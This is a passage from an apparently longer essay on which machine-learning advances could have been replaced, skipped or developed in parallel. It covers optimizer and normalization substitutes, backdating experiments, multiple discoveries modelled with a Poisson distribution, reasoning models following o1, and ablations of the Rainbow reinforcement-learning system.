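Each run used the same amount of text, so the runs with large batches took only a sixteenth as many steps as those with small ones. Given more steps, SGD caught up with Adam. With very small batches and long training, it did slightly better than Adam, including in a model with a billion weights that Srećković and colleagues trained for 850,000 steps on 16 sequences at a time.

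They explain the pattern with a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Suppose a weight's true gradient is a tenth as large as the noise from a single example. One example then gives the right sign 54% of the time, and a batch of 100 gives it 84% of the time. On average, each update moves the weight 0.08 of a full step in the right direction with one example and 0.68 with 100, so the larger batch makes much faster progress. SGD's average step is the true gradient times the step size at any batch size, so a larger batch hardly helps it early in training.

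Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, extended the comparison to images, human DNA and graphs. In each case the advantage moved from SGD towards Adam as batches grew, but the crossover point varied and came at much larger batches for images. They also tested whether attention causes the gap. At 1,024 sequences per batch, SGD's final loss on text was about 8% higher than Adam's in a Transformer, and about 10% higher when they replaced attention with a gated form of convolution. The gap therefore doesn't depend on attention, and image-recognition Transformers sometimes trained better with SGD.

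Adam was probably replaceable for training the first Transformer, though this is an inference. Vaswani and colleagues used batches of about 25,000 tokens in each language, close to the table's smallest batch size of 32,768 tokens. SGD might still have failed, because their task was translation and their network arranged its normalization differently. Also, nobody in 2017 knew the settings that made SGD work in 2025.

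In large-scale training, however, small batches are slow because they require many small steps in sequence, whereas many chips can work on one large batch at the same time. Srećković and colleagues call SGD highly inefficient for realistic training for this reason. Without Adam or something like it, the same model might have been possible, but the experiments behind later results would have taken longer. How much the optimizer matters depends on whether one measures time or total compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured compute and found that the choice of optimizer gave a compute-equivalent gain of less than twofold in small Transformers.

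### Deep networks without pretraining or normalization

In 2010 researchers still usually pretrained deep networks one layer at a time. That year Dan Cireşan and three colleagues trained networks with up to five hidden layers by plain backpropagation from random starting weights, without pretraining or convolutions. Their best network had an error of 0.35% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which was lower than any earlier published result. The researchers attributed this to large networks, a constant supply of slightly distorted copies of the training digits, and graphics processors that made training many times faster.

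Layer-wise pretraining was therefore a replaceable step for networks of this depth. The method that replaced it was twenty-four years old, and the main change was new hardware, so a resource dependency took the place of a component dependency. The experiment is weaker evidence about networks with tens of layers, or about problems where distorting the examples doesn't yield useful new ones.

In 2018, Lechao Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 10,000 layers, without shortcuts or batch normalization, by choosing the starting weights carefully. If each layer shrank the signal by 1%, 10,000 layers would shrink it by a factor of more than 10⁴³. To avoid this, they started each filter with an orthogonal matrix at its centre and zeros everywhere else. An orthogonal matrix can change a vector's direction but not its length.

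Xiao and colleagues showed that networks without shortcuts could learn even beyond the depth at which plain networks had begun to get worse. They did not show that their plain networks recognized images as accurately as residual networks did, so the experiment doesn't establish that image recognition would have reached the same accuracy without shortcuts.

Fixup, which Hongyi Zhang, Yann Dauphin and Tengyu Ma published in 2019, removes normalization but keeps the shortcuts. Without normalization, the additions in a residual network make its values grow from block to block. If each block adds as much variance as it receives, the variance doubles with each block and is about 10¹⁵ times as large after 50 blocks. Fixup scales down the starting weights according to the depth of the network and sets the last layer of each block to zero, so that at first every block passes its input on unchanged.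 Zhang, Dauphin and Ma trained residual networks of up to 10,000 layers with Fixup. They also reported competitive results in image classification and translation when they used extra measures against overfitting.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced layer normalization with a function they call dynamic tanh:

y = γ · tanh(αx) + β.

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that leaves small values almost unchanged and squashes large ones towards 1 or −1. The network learns α, γ and β during training. Unlike normalization, which has to average over many values, dynamic tanh transforms each value separately.

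The table shows the percentage of ImageNet pictures that each network classified correctly. The first two networks are image-recognition Transformers, normally trained with layer normalization, and the others are older convolutional networks with batch normalization. Zhu and colleagues also tested Fixup and σReparam, a 2023 method that limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

| Network | Normalization | Dynamic tanh | σReparam | Fixup |
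|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 82.3 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 77.2 |
| ViT-L | 83.1 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 68.9 | not tested | not tested |
| VGG19 | 72.7 | 71.0 | not tested | not tested |

In the Transformers, two quite different substitutes did as well as normalization. Zhu and colleagues also trained language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and the models' final loss was within 0.01 of that of the normalized versions. For these models, they had to tune the starting value of α and add one more learned number near the input. Similar results in speech recognition and DNA modelling suggest that the finding is not peculiar to one task.

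Networks without normalization still need a substitute for it. When Zhu and colleagues removed the squashing function from dynamic tanh and kept only the learned scale α, training diverged. Replacing normalization with dynamic tanh also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by more than seven percentage points. They think this may be because these older networks normalize after every weight layer. Normalization is therefore replaceable in Transformers, but dynamic tanh doesn't show that it was replaceable in the residual networks of 2015. Fixup is better evidence for those networks, although, judging by the table, it seems to work poorly in image-recognition Transformers. In that comparison, Zhu and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival, and they did only a simple search for a good step size for each.

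A network can also need a part during training and do without it afterwards. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* cites an experiment that removed normalization from trained GPT-2 models by training them a little further without it. The largest model's loss rose by only about 0.03. This is weaker evidence that normalization was unnecessary than training without it from the start would be, because the weights still came from a normalized network.

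### Later methods in older networks

Andrej Karpathy ran the best-known backdating experiment in 2022 and described it in a blog post for a machine-learning conference. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) has since turned the post into a course exercise. Karpathy rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, which had fewer than 10,000 weights and was trained on 7,291 images. The original network made 102 mistakes on 2,007 test digits. The original data seem to be lost, so Karpathy used shrunken MNIST digits, on which his copy made 82 mistakes. He then added later methods one after another without enlarging the network.

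| Change, added to those above | Mistakes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 | 4.09% |
| Loss function designed for choosing between categories | 87 | 4.38% |
| A variant of Adam | 72 | 3.59% |
| Shifted copies of the images, 60 passes through the data instead of 23 | 43 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectifiers, 80 passes | 32 | 1.59% |
| About seven times as many images | 24 | 1.25% |

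Later methods cut the mistakes by about 60%. Adding more images without those methods cut them from 82 to 54, or by about a third. The smaller reductions are weak evidence, since chance alone would move a count of 82 by about nine in either direction. The order in which the changes were made also affects how much each one appears to help. Dropout was the last method added, when only 43 mistakes remained.

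Shifting images and dropout accounted for most of the improvement, and neither uses any component invented between 1989 and 2012. Shifting an image by one pixel takes no theory, and dropout is hardly more complicated. Karpathy found that rectifiers alone made little difference. LeCun's group could have run all of this on its own workstation, although training would have taken almost twelve days instead of three.

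Researchers in 1989 lacked fast feedback. Karpathy's laptop ran the original training in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989, so he could test and discard an idea within minutes. Each attempt would have taken them days, and nobody knew which of the many possible changes were worth trying. More people with more workstations could have shared that search.

Other later inventions, unlike dropout, depended on scale and would have been no use in 1989. Karpathy built a miniature image-recognition Transformer about the same size as the convolutional network, and it did worse. He thought that shortcut connections and normalization mattered only in much larger networks, and that further gains would have needed a larger model and so a bigger computer.

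*ResNet Strikes Back*, by Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou (2021), applied newer training methods to ResNet-50, a residual network from 2015. It kept the architecture and changed the optimizer, loss function, training length and data augmentation. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 80.4%, from about 76% with an ordinary recipe. Papers that trained a new architecture with a new recipe and compared it with ResNet-50's old published score had therefore credited the architecture with gains that came from training. A large part of the progress between 2015 and 2021 did not need a new architecture as a component.

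Zhuang Liu and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of training and architecture when they developed ConvNeXt. They started from ResNet-50, which had 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, and raised this to 78.8% with a modern training recipe alone. They then changed the architecture step by step, including using larger filters, fewer activation functions and layer normalization in place of batch normalization, and reached 82.0%. Swin, an image-recognition Transformer that uses a similar amount of computation, scored 81.3%. Training therefore accounted for 2.7 points of ConvNeXt's gain and architecture for 3.2, and neither improvement needed attention.

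Zhu and colleagues retrained larger versions in 2025 and got the same ordering. The base ConvNeXt reached 83.7% and the base image Transformer 82.3%, although both used a training recipe based on ConvNeXt's own. Attention was therefore replaceable for ImageNet classification at this scale. However, ConvNeXt's designers chose many of their changes by looking at Swin, so ConvNeXt has an idea dependency on the Transformers it matched.

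Leo Feng and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about language and other sequences in *Were RNNs All We Needed?* In an ordinary LSTM the gates depend on the network's previous output, so it has to process a sentence one position at a time. Feng and colleagues made the gates depend only on the current input. Each update of the memory h then has the form

new h = a · old h + b,

where the network can calculate a and b for all positions in advance. Two updates in a row combine into one of the same form, with a₂a₁ as the multiplier and a₂b₁ + b₂ as the addition. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. For 512 positions this takes a number of rounds proportional to 9, the number of times 512 can be halved, instead of 512 steps in sequence. At this length, their simplified LSTM trained 235 times as fast per step as a normal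 one. On a small collection of Shakespeare's text, its loss was almost identical to a Transformer's.

This result matters more for the critical path than any of the others. The eleven-link chain in the dated table does not include normalization, shortcuts or Adam, so finding a replacement for any of them does not shorten it. If GPT could have run on the simplified LSTM, that one network would replace four links, from sequence-to-sequence learning to the Transformer, and shorten the chain to eight.

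The simplified LSTM's match on a small text collection doesn't show that it could have supported GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues found that a standard LSTM needed more and more compute relative to a Transformer as the target performance rose. They did not test the simplified version, which might do better or worse. We still don't know whether attention can be replaced in large models, as it can in small ones.

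### The problem of hindsight

Most of the substitutes came years after the methods they replaced, too late to serve as alternatives when those methods were first needed, and the people who found them knew exactly what they had to match. If researchers could find a substitute only by studying the original, the original was still a necessary step, and the experiment shows only that they could drop it afterwards.

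Dynamic tanh fits this objection closely. Zhu and colleagues got the idea by plotting the inputs of trained normalization layers against their outputs and noticing S-shaped curves. Nobody could have made those plots before normalization existed. During training, dynamic tanh's α also settled close to the reciprocal of the standard deviation of the values, which is the factor normalization would have multiplied them by. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a similar function mathematically from layer normalization. Dynamic tanh therefore has a clear idea dependency on normalization, even though it has no component dependency on it. The objection applies less to σReparam, because it limits the weights directly and does not imitate normalization's curves.

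The objection is much weaker for Cireşan and colleagues. They published only four years after layer-wise pretraining, and apart from using graphics processors, their techniques were old. Pretraining may still have helped by persuading people that deep networks were worth pursuing. SGD is older than Adam and did not depend on it, but Srećković and colleagues knew from Adam's scores what a well-trained model should achieve, so they had a reason to keep tuning when SGD did poorly.

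The work of Xiao and colleagues is an intermediate case. Orthogonal starting weights had been published by 2014, before residual networks, but there was no theory of how to use them in very deep convolutional networks, and perhaps no reason to want one. Residual networks supplied the reason by showing that great depth could be useful.

How much hindsight matters depends on what a researcher would have had to know in advance. Hindsight spared Karpathy the failed attempts, but a large enough group could have found dropout, shifted images and a different momentum setting by trying many ideas in parallel. These substitutes still show that the necessary chain was shorter, though they understate the work of finding it. Dynamic tanh is different because its designers needed measurements that only the original could provide, and a larger group in 2014 would not have had them.

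Removal experiments can also overstate how much a predecessor was needed. An established method has had years of tuning, while its replacement is usually run with settings chosen for the established method. Zhu and colleagues, for example, mostly trained dynamic tanh with the settings that suited normalization. A failed removal may therefore only mean that nobody has yet found the right settings. Around 2020, researchers reported that SGD could not train Transformer language models, and this was accepted as a fact about Transformers. Five years later, the failure turned out to be mostly due to large batches.

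## Discoveries made independently at nearly the same time

The people who found replacements for normalization or Adam knew the method they had to match. Two teams that independently solve the same problem at the same time don't have that advantage. Both must have had access to everything they needed from earlier research, and the result would have arrived even if one team had given up. Sociologists call this a multiple discovery, or a multiple, and they call a result that only one team finds a singleton.

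### The argument for inevitability

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. One of their examples, quoted in Kelly's *Convergence* (2010), is the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have thought of independently. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether it was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. In a dependency graph, those two are the electric railway's predecessors, and anyone can start on it once both exist.

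Robert Merton, also a sociologist, went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so singletons are what need explaining. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's results were still unknown when he died, and other people rediscovered them. Merton also thought that many singletons would have been multiples if one person's publication had not stopped others from completing the same discovery. He argued that scientists' anxiety about being first suggests they believe this themselves, which Brooke counts among his more plausible arguments.

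*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) gives two conditions for the hypothesis: the necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and a fair number of investigators must be paying attention to the problem. Merton also admits a large gap in the evidence. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they don't know how many competent people it takes to make success likely.

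### The Poisson model

A simple model can estimate what the lists leave out. Suppose many people each have a small chance of finding a result, independently of one another, and on average μ of them succeed. The chance that exactly k people succeed then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μᵏ / k!

The chance that nobody finds the result is e^(−μ). The chance of a single discoverer is μ · e^(−μ), and the chance of two is (μ²/2) · e^(−μ). Dividing the last by the one before gives

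doubles / singles = μ/2.

Anyone with a full count of singles and doubles could therefore work out μ, and from μ the share of results that everyone missed.

If μ is 1, nobody finds a possible result 37% of the time, one person finds it 37% of the time, two do so 18% of the time, and three or more do so 8% of the time. Even with half as many doubles as singles, more than a third of the possible results are never found. To bring that share down to 5%, μ would have to be 3. About five in six of the results that anyone found would then be found by more than one person, so a field in which most discoveries were inevitable would have many repeats.

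In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared this model with the 264 multiples that Merton had collected. The right-hand column shows the model's predictions for 1,000 possible results with μ = 1.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's count | Poisson prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | unknown | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
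| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The fit is good for two, three and four discoverers, but the total of 1,000 was chosen to make the rows line up, and nobody had counted the first two rows. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, Simonton reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in those of Ogburn and Thomas. Unlike them, he concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries are never made and that luck plays a major part in the rest. He also thought that the lists omit many multiples with only a few discoverers. If so, the true μ is lower than 1 and the share of missed discoveries is higher.

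The model fits the bottom rows badly. It predicts about four results with five or more discoverers, but Merton counted 17. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same long tail in four datasets and rejected the Poisson model, though not Merton's claim of inevitability. A likely reason for the tail is that μ differs between problems, because some attract far more people than others.

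This variation undermines the estimate of what everyone missed. Suppose half of all problems attract nobody and the other half have a μ of 2. Only the popular half produces any discoveries, and in that half doubles are as common as singles. A historian would infer that μ is 2 and that people miss 14% of results, when they actually miss 57%.

### Cases in machine learning

Backpropagation is the oldest case and the most spread out in time. Seppo Linnainmaa described the calculation in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, using it to trace how rounding errors affect the result of a long computation. He did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos derived it in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and published an application to neural networks in 1982. David Parker filed a report on it at Stanford in 1982 and wrote it up in 1985. Yann LeCun also published a related procedure in 1985, in French.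 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams issued a technical report in September 1985. In their October 1986 paper, they acknowledged that Parker and LeCun had independently found variants.

The people who independently discovered backpropagation shared little beyond the chain rule of calculus, which was about three hundred years old, so a lack of mathematical knowledge can't have been the obstacle before 1982. Cheaper computers and renewed interest in neural networks better explain the cluster, which fits Merton's second condition. The case also shows that a discovery can be made without having any effect. Few people in the field noticed Werbos's thesis, whereas the 1986 paper showed networks learning useful internal features and many people took up the method. Merton argued that repeated discoveries are useful because each one gives other scientists another chance to notice.

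The more recent cases are much closer together.

| Result | First public version | Later versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 20 December 2013 | 16 January 2014 | 27 days |
| Flow matching | 7 September 2022 | 30 September and 6 October 2022 | 29 days |
| Speculative decoding | 30 November 2022 | 2 February 2023 | 64 days |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | 20 January 2025 (R1) | 20 January 2025 (Kimi k1.5) | none |

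A variational autoencoder learns to describe each picture by a few random numbers, and to draw a picture from such numbers. Backpropagation can't pass through a random draw, because there is no slope to follow. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam, and Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind in London, found the same way around this. The program draws a number ε from a fixed distribution and computes

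z = m + s · ε,

where the network chooses m and s. All the randomness is in ε, so the gradient can flow through m and s. Kingma and Welling later added a note that the DeepMind team had worked independently of them. Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla also used the trick in 2014, for a wider class of statistical models, so losing either of the first two teams would probably have made little difference.

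Flow matching trains a network to turn noise into data, such as pictures, by moving it gradually along a path. In the simplest version, the point a fraction t of the way along is

xₜ = (1 − t) · noise + t · picture,

and the network learns to predict the direction of travel, which is picture − noise. Xingchao Liu, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu called their method rectified flow, and added a second round of training to straighten the paths. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden called theirs stochastic interpolants and first used a path built from sines and cosines. Yaron Lipman and colleagues gave flow matching its name and treated a whole family of paths. All three teams submitted to the same conference, with a deadline of 28 September 2022. The first preprint had then been public for only three weeks, which is hardly enough time to read it, copy the idea and run the experiments.

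Speculative decoding speeds up a large language model, which normally needs one pass through the network for every token. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the large model gives a token probability p and the small model gave it q, the program keeps the token with probability

min(1, p/q),

and otherwise draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output then has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias at Google published this first. Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that they had worked concurrently and independently, and that the core idea was the same. Even the rule for keeping tokens matched. But the two laboratories had the same owner, and both built on a 2018 method from Google in which a model drafts several words and then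 checks them.

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi k1.5, released their reasoning models on the same day. Both used reinforcement learning with automatic checks and compared answers within a group. Neither used a tree search through partial answers or a second network to grade each step. Unlike DeepSeek's R1-Zero, Kimi k1.5 started with worked examples of long reasoning. Moonshot also trained it on images. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics contest, and Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5%.

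The teams in each of the four recent cases had read many of the same papers. This fits the claim that the prerequisites were public, but it limits what we can infer from the number of teams. For example, diffusion models, which also turn noise into pictures, became very successful between 2020 and 2022 and were the background to all three versions of flow matching. Without them, the field might have had none of the three. Because three teams developed flow matching, the field could have lost any one of them, but it doesn't follow that it could have done without diffusion models, which may still lie on the critical path.

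### Highway networks and residual networks

Whether residual networks belong in this list depends on how strictly one defines "independent" and "the same discovery". Highway networks appeared seven months earlier, and Kaiming He and colleagues cited them but described them as concurrent work. Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of highway networks, has argued that a residual network is simply a highway network with its gates open.

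The algebra partly supports him. Srivastava and colleagues first wrote their layer with two gates:

y = T · H(x) + C · x.

A highway layer computes H(x)·T + x·C, so setting both gates, T and C, to 1 gives the residual layer, H(x) + x. But the networks trained in "Highway Networks" set C to 1 − T, and then no value of T gives the residual layer. The closest is T = ½, which gives half of it, and a signal carried straight through 50 such layers would shrink by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Fixing both gates at 1 was therefore a small but real change.

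The seven-month gap matters a great deal for credit, but for the speed of the field it matters more whether very deep networks would have arrived by about the end of 2015 without one of the teams. Without He and colleagues, the field would still have had very deep networks, because highway networks already existed, but the simpler and more accurate kind might have been delayed. The effect of losing Srivastava and colleagues is harder to judge, because nobody outside He's team knows how far its work had got by May.

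### How much o1 gave away

DeepSeek and Moonshot worked independently of each other, as far as anyone knows, but not of OpenAI. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked when it released o1 on 12 September 2024, just over four months before DeepSeek and Moonshot released theirs. DeepSeek has also acknowledged that its base model was trained partly on web pages containing text generated by OpenAI's models.

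OpenAI revealed some of its method along with its results. It said in its announcement that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, and it included graphs in which accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time spent thinking. It also published several complete chains of thought, though the product hid them. OpenAI did not explain how it had scored the answers, whether it had used tree search, or what data it had trained on.

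Even partial information of this kind can shorten a search. Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible ideas, exactly one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Finding the one that works by testing them in random order takes 5.5 months on average. If an announcement lets the laboratory rule out seven ideas, the average falls to two months. The laboratory also becomes more willing to commit expensive chips because it knows that success is possible.

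The timing suggests that o1 had a considerable effect. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI announced o1, and Alibaba released a reasoning model eight days later. But these companies could hardly have started from nothing in ten weeks. In February 2024, DeepSeek had already published the algorithm that compares answers within a group, and had used it to improve a model's performance in mathematics. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had trained a model on its own explanations, keeping only those that led to correct answers.

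OpenAI also left others to work out much of how o1 was built. Many outsiders guessed that it depended on tree search or on grading each step, which OpenAI had studied in 2023. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither had worked well for it. The o1 announcement probably saved DeepSeek months rather than years, but that is a guess about what would have happened without o1. R1 and Kimi k1.5 are better evidence about the period after September 2024, when anyone with a strong enough base model could attempt the next step and no single follower was essential.

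### When two discoveries count as the same

A loose standard of sameness makes multiples look common. Linnainmaa's calculation and Rumelhart's are the same mathematics, but only Rumelhart's is a way to train neural networks. Counting them as one discovery adds a multiple, but if every detail had to match, there would be hardly any multiples. The standard for timing can be loose too. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) includes single-wall carbon nanotubes, which people usually credit to two groups in the 1990s, although Russian researchers had apparently reported them in the 1950s. Rediscovery after forty years is evidence that someone would eventually find the result, but not that they would find it soon.

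For tracing the critical path, it is useful to count a discovery as a multiple if later researchers could have built on any version of it. Speculative decoding and the variational autoencoder clearly meet this standard. So do the three versions of flow matching, since later work draws on them almost interchangeably.

Li and colleagues tried to apply a similar standard automatically. They looked for highly cited papers that had displaced their most-cited reference, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper without the old one. They counted two papers that displaced the same reference as one multiple discovery. Their examples include the double helix, which they credit to Watson and Crick and, independently, to Franklin and Gosling, because both pairs displaced an incorrect three-stranded model. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray evidence, so the discoveries were not independent.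 The method can also miss real multiples. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), the index behind it goes wrong if one of the simultaneous papers cites the other, as machine-learning papers often do.

### How often it happens

Every list of discoveries made independently more than once was compiled by people looking for such cases, so it can't show how common they are. Estimating the rate requires counting all discoveries, including those made only once. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews several attempts to estimate this rate, none of them in machine learning.

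| Field | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four sciences, 1966 | Scientists whose current project someone else had already completed | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Proteins that two or more teams worked out independently | 2.9% |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Lasting new technical terms that two or more papers introduced in the same year | 5.6% |
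| US patents, 1998–2014 | Formal disputes over who invented something first | 0.02% |

The figure for structural biology is the most reliable, because almost all teams deposit their results in a shared database before publication, even if another team publishes first. The 5.6% figure is probably too high, since the same person may have written both papers. If the simple Poisson model held, a rate of 2.9% would imply an average (μ) of about 0.06 discoveries per possible result, and 94% of possible results would go undiscovered.

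Important results attract more researchers. In structural biology, papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing a given idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 54% to 67%. If the yearly chance is 10%, that figure is 12%. He concludes that the main advances in knowledge would probably happen without any particular individual, but that most smaller ones might not. Important results that nobody recognizes as important in advance are the most easily lost.

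Another way to test whether research is a single chain is to look at communities that lost contact with one another. During the First World War, as Clancy recounts, scientific papers from the opposing sides became less similar in topic each year. Soviet and American mathematicians also drifted apart during the Cold War, and when contact resumed, the American Persi Diaconis got Soviet help with a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years. In a single chain, both sides would have been working on the same next step, so these groups evidently had many other things to work on.

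Nobody seems to have measured the rate in machine learning. Li and colleagues left out conference papers, which make up most of the field's publications, and no database covers finished but unpublished results. A team that is beaten to a result may drop its project or fold it into another paper, and companies keep many results to themselves. The problem is familiar enough that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has treated papers that appeared within two months of a submission as contemporaneous, so that reviewers do not reject the later one for lack of novelty. The rate is probably well above 3% for prominent results, given how many people read the same preprints within days, but the five cases here can't establish that, because they are famous and four of them were chosen for their short gaps.

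### Insurance and wasted effort

Overlap between teams protects a field against losing one of them, but it also means that each team adds little. With 1,000 open problems and an average of one discovery per problem (μ = 1), people make 1,000 discoveries, of which 632 are different and 368 are repeats. Doubling the number of people raises μ to 2 and the number of different discoveries to 865, an increase of only 37%. With a μ of 0.06, as in structural biology, doubling the number of people would produce 94% more.

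A high rate of independent, nearly simultaneous discoveries suggests that many researchers are waiting for the same few earlier results. Adding people is then less likely to speed up the field, at least if the newcomers choose problems in the same way as everyone else. If such discoveries are rare, that suggests there are more results ready to be worked on than people to work on them.

Duplication can still save time if success depends on luck. *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos?* (2011) models proofs of a theorem as arriving at random from researchers who work in isolation. In such a model, two equally good teams halve the average wait for the first success but don't shorten the experiments. If the search for an idea takes a random time that averages twelve months, and the training runs that follow take three, one team needs fifteen months on average, two independent teams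 need nine and four need six.

Short gaps between discoveries suggest that luck was not the main thing separating the teams. If two teams each faced a random search averaging twelve months, the second would finish on average twelve months after the first. An average gap of one month would require about thirteen such teams, or a common event that started everyone at the same time, such as the success of diffusion models or the announcement of o1. However, the observed gaps are biased toward short ones, because a team that is a year behind usually stops when it reads the other team's paper, and the long gap goes unrecorded.

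Merton objected to calling this duplication waste. He accepted that a second team may be unnecessary on routine problems, but argued that on hard ones, funders who support only one team to save money may end up with no solution. Independent results also confirm each other. After R1 and Kimi k1.5, it was much less likely that training without tree search had worked only because of some peculiarity of one company's model. Merton proposed looking for the point beyond which another team hardly improves the odds. In the Poisson model, raising μ from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of failure from 37% to 14%, while raising it from 3 to 4 cuts it from 5% to 2%. An extra team is worth more on the critical path, where any delay holds up everything after it, than on a side branch, where that team would usually do better to start on something else.

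## Branches developed separately and then combined

Different teams often improve the same system in different ways. If their improvements still help when combined in one system, the branches were loosely coupled, and the teams could have worked on them at the same time. To test this, researchers need to add each improvement to the original system by itself and also remove each one from the combined system. If an improvement helps only in the combined system, it has a component dependency on another part of that system. One that helps alone but makes no difference in the combined system is redundant, because another part already provides the same benefit.

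### Six extensions of a game-playing system

In 2013 researchers at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. A convolutional network takes in the last four frames, s, and estimates the total future reward q(s, a) for each possible action a. Later rewards count for less. If an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, training adjusts the weights to reduce

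(r + γ · max q′(s′, a′) − q(s, a))²,

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ, the discount on later rewards, is 0.99. Here q′ is an older copy of the network, which the program updates only occasionally so that the target stays still for a while. The program stores the last million moves and trains on random samples of them.

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six extensions of DQN:

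- Double Q-learning corrects a bias. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, so this method picks the next action with the current network but takes its value from the older copy.
- Prioritized replay trains more often on the moves where the network's error was largest.
- A dueling network estimates the value of the situation separately from the advantage of each action.
- Multi-step learning adds up the actual rewards from several moves, three in Rainbow, before relying on an estimate.
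- Distributional learning predicts the probabilities of 51 possible totals between −10 and 10, where DQN predicts only the average.
- Noisy networks add learned random noise to the weights, which replaces DQN's occasional random actions as a way of exploring.

Hessel and colleagues tested the combination on 57 Atari games. They scaled each game's scores so that random play gets 0% and the average human expert gets 100%, then took the median across the games.

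| System | Median score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 79% |
| With double Q-learning | 117% |
| With noisy networks | 118% |
| With double Q-learning and prioritized replay | 140% |
| With double Q-learning and a dueling network | 151% |
| With distributional learning | 164% |
| Rainbow (all six) | 223% |

Rainbow also learned much faster, matching DQN's final performance after 7 million frames of a 200-million-frame run. The extensions worked together, but their gains overlapped. Rainbow's lead over DQN is 144 points, while the separate gains in the table add up to 219 points even without counting multi-step learning.

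The table is an imperfect comparison of six separate branches. Prioritized replay and dueling networks were already combined with double Q-learning when their inventors tested them, and multi-step learning has no row because its published score came from a different kind of system. Some of the other scores come from the original papers.

In the removal experiments, taking out prioritized replay or multi-step learning hurt performance most, and the full system beat both of these reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Without distributional learning, the system matched the full version for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind. Noisy networks helped overall but slightly hurt performance in some games.

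Removing the dueling network or double Q-learning hardly changed the median. Hessel and colleagues suggest that double Q-learning made little difference because distributional learning could not predict total rewards above 10. The real totals were often higher, so the combined system underestimated rewards and there was no overestimation left to correct. If this explanation is right, a later branch made an earlier one redundant by accident. Double Q-learning might matter again if the system could predict a wider range of totals.

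DQN, the six extensions and Rainbow make eight results, and the longest chain has three, running from DQN through any one extension to Rainbow. If each result took equally long, an unlimited number of teams could finish at most 2.7 times as fast as one team. With twenty extensions instead of six, the limit would be 7.3. The chain of famous advances that ends in reasoning models is much more sequential, with a limit of about 1.8.

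The six branches were less separate than they appear in this graph. Multi-step learning dates from 1988, but members of the Rainbow team had helped write the papers that introduced the other five to deep networks. They worked at one company and all built on DQN. Branches from laboratories with different software and habits might have been harder to combine.

### Rainbow on other tasks

*Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) repeated the additions and removals on four small control problems and five miniature Atari games. Combining everything still gave the best system overall. But distributional learning, which had scored highest on its own on the full games, sometimes made plain DQN worse, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped. Whether a branch is useful therefore depends partly on the task.

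Obando-Ceron and Castro also found that DQN did much better on these small tasks with plain squared error than with the usual loss function, which gives less weight to large errors. With squared error, DQN sometimes beat the full Rainbow system. A simple change to DQN can evidently help as much as several separately developed improvements, at least on small problems.

*Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) describes a system that controls simulated bodies. Removing multi-step learning, double Q-learning or prioritized replay mostly slowed learning on the harder tasks, but the system usually still reached about the same final performance.

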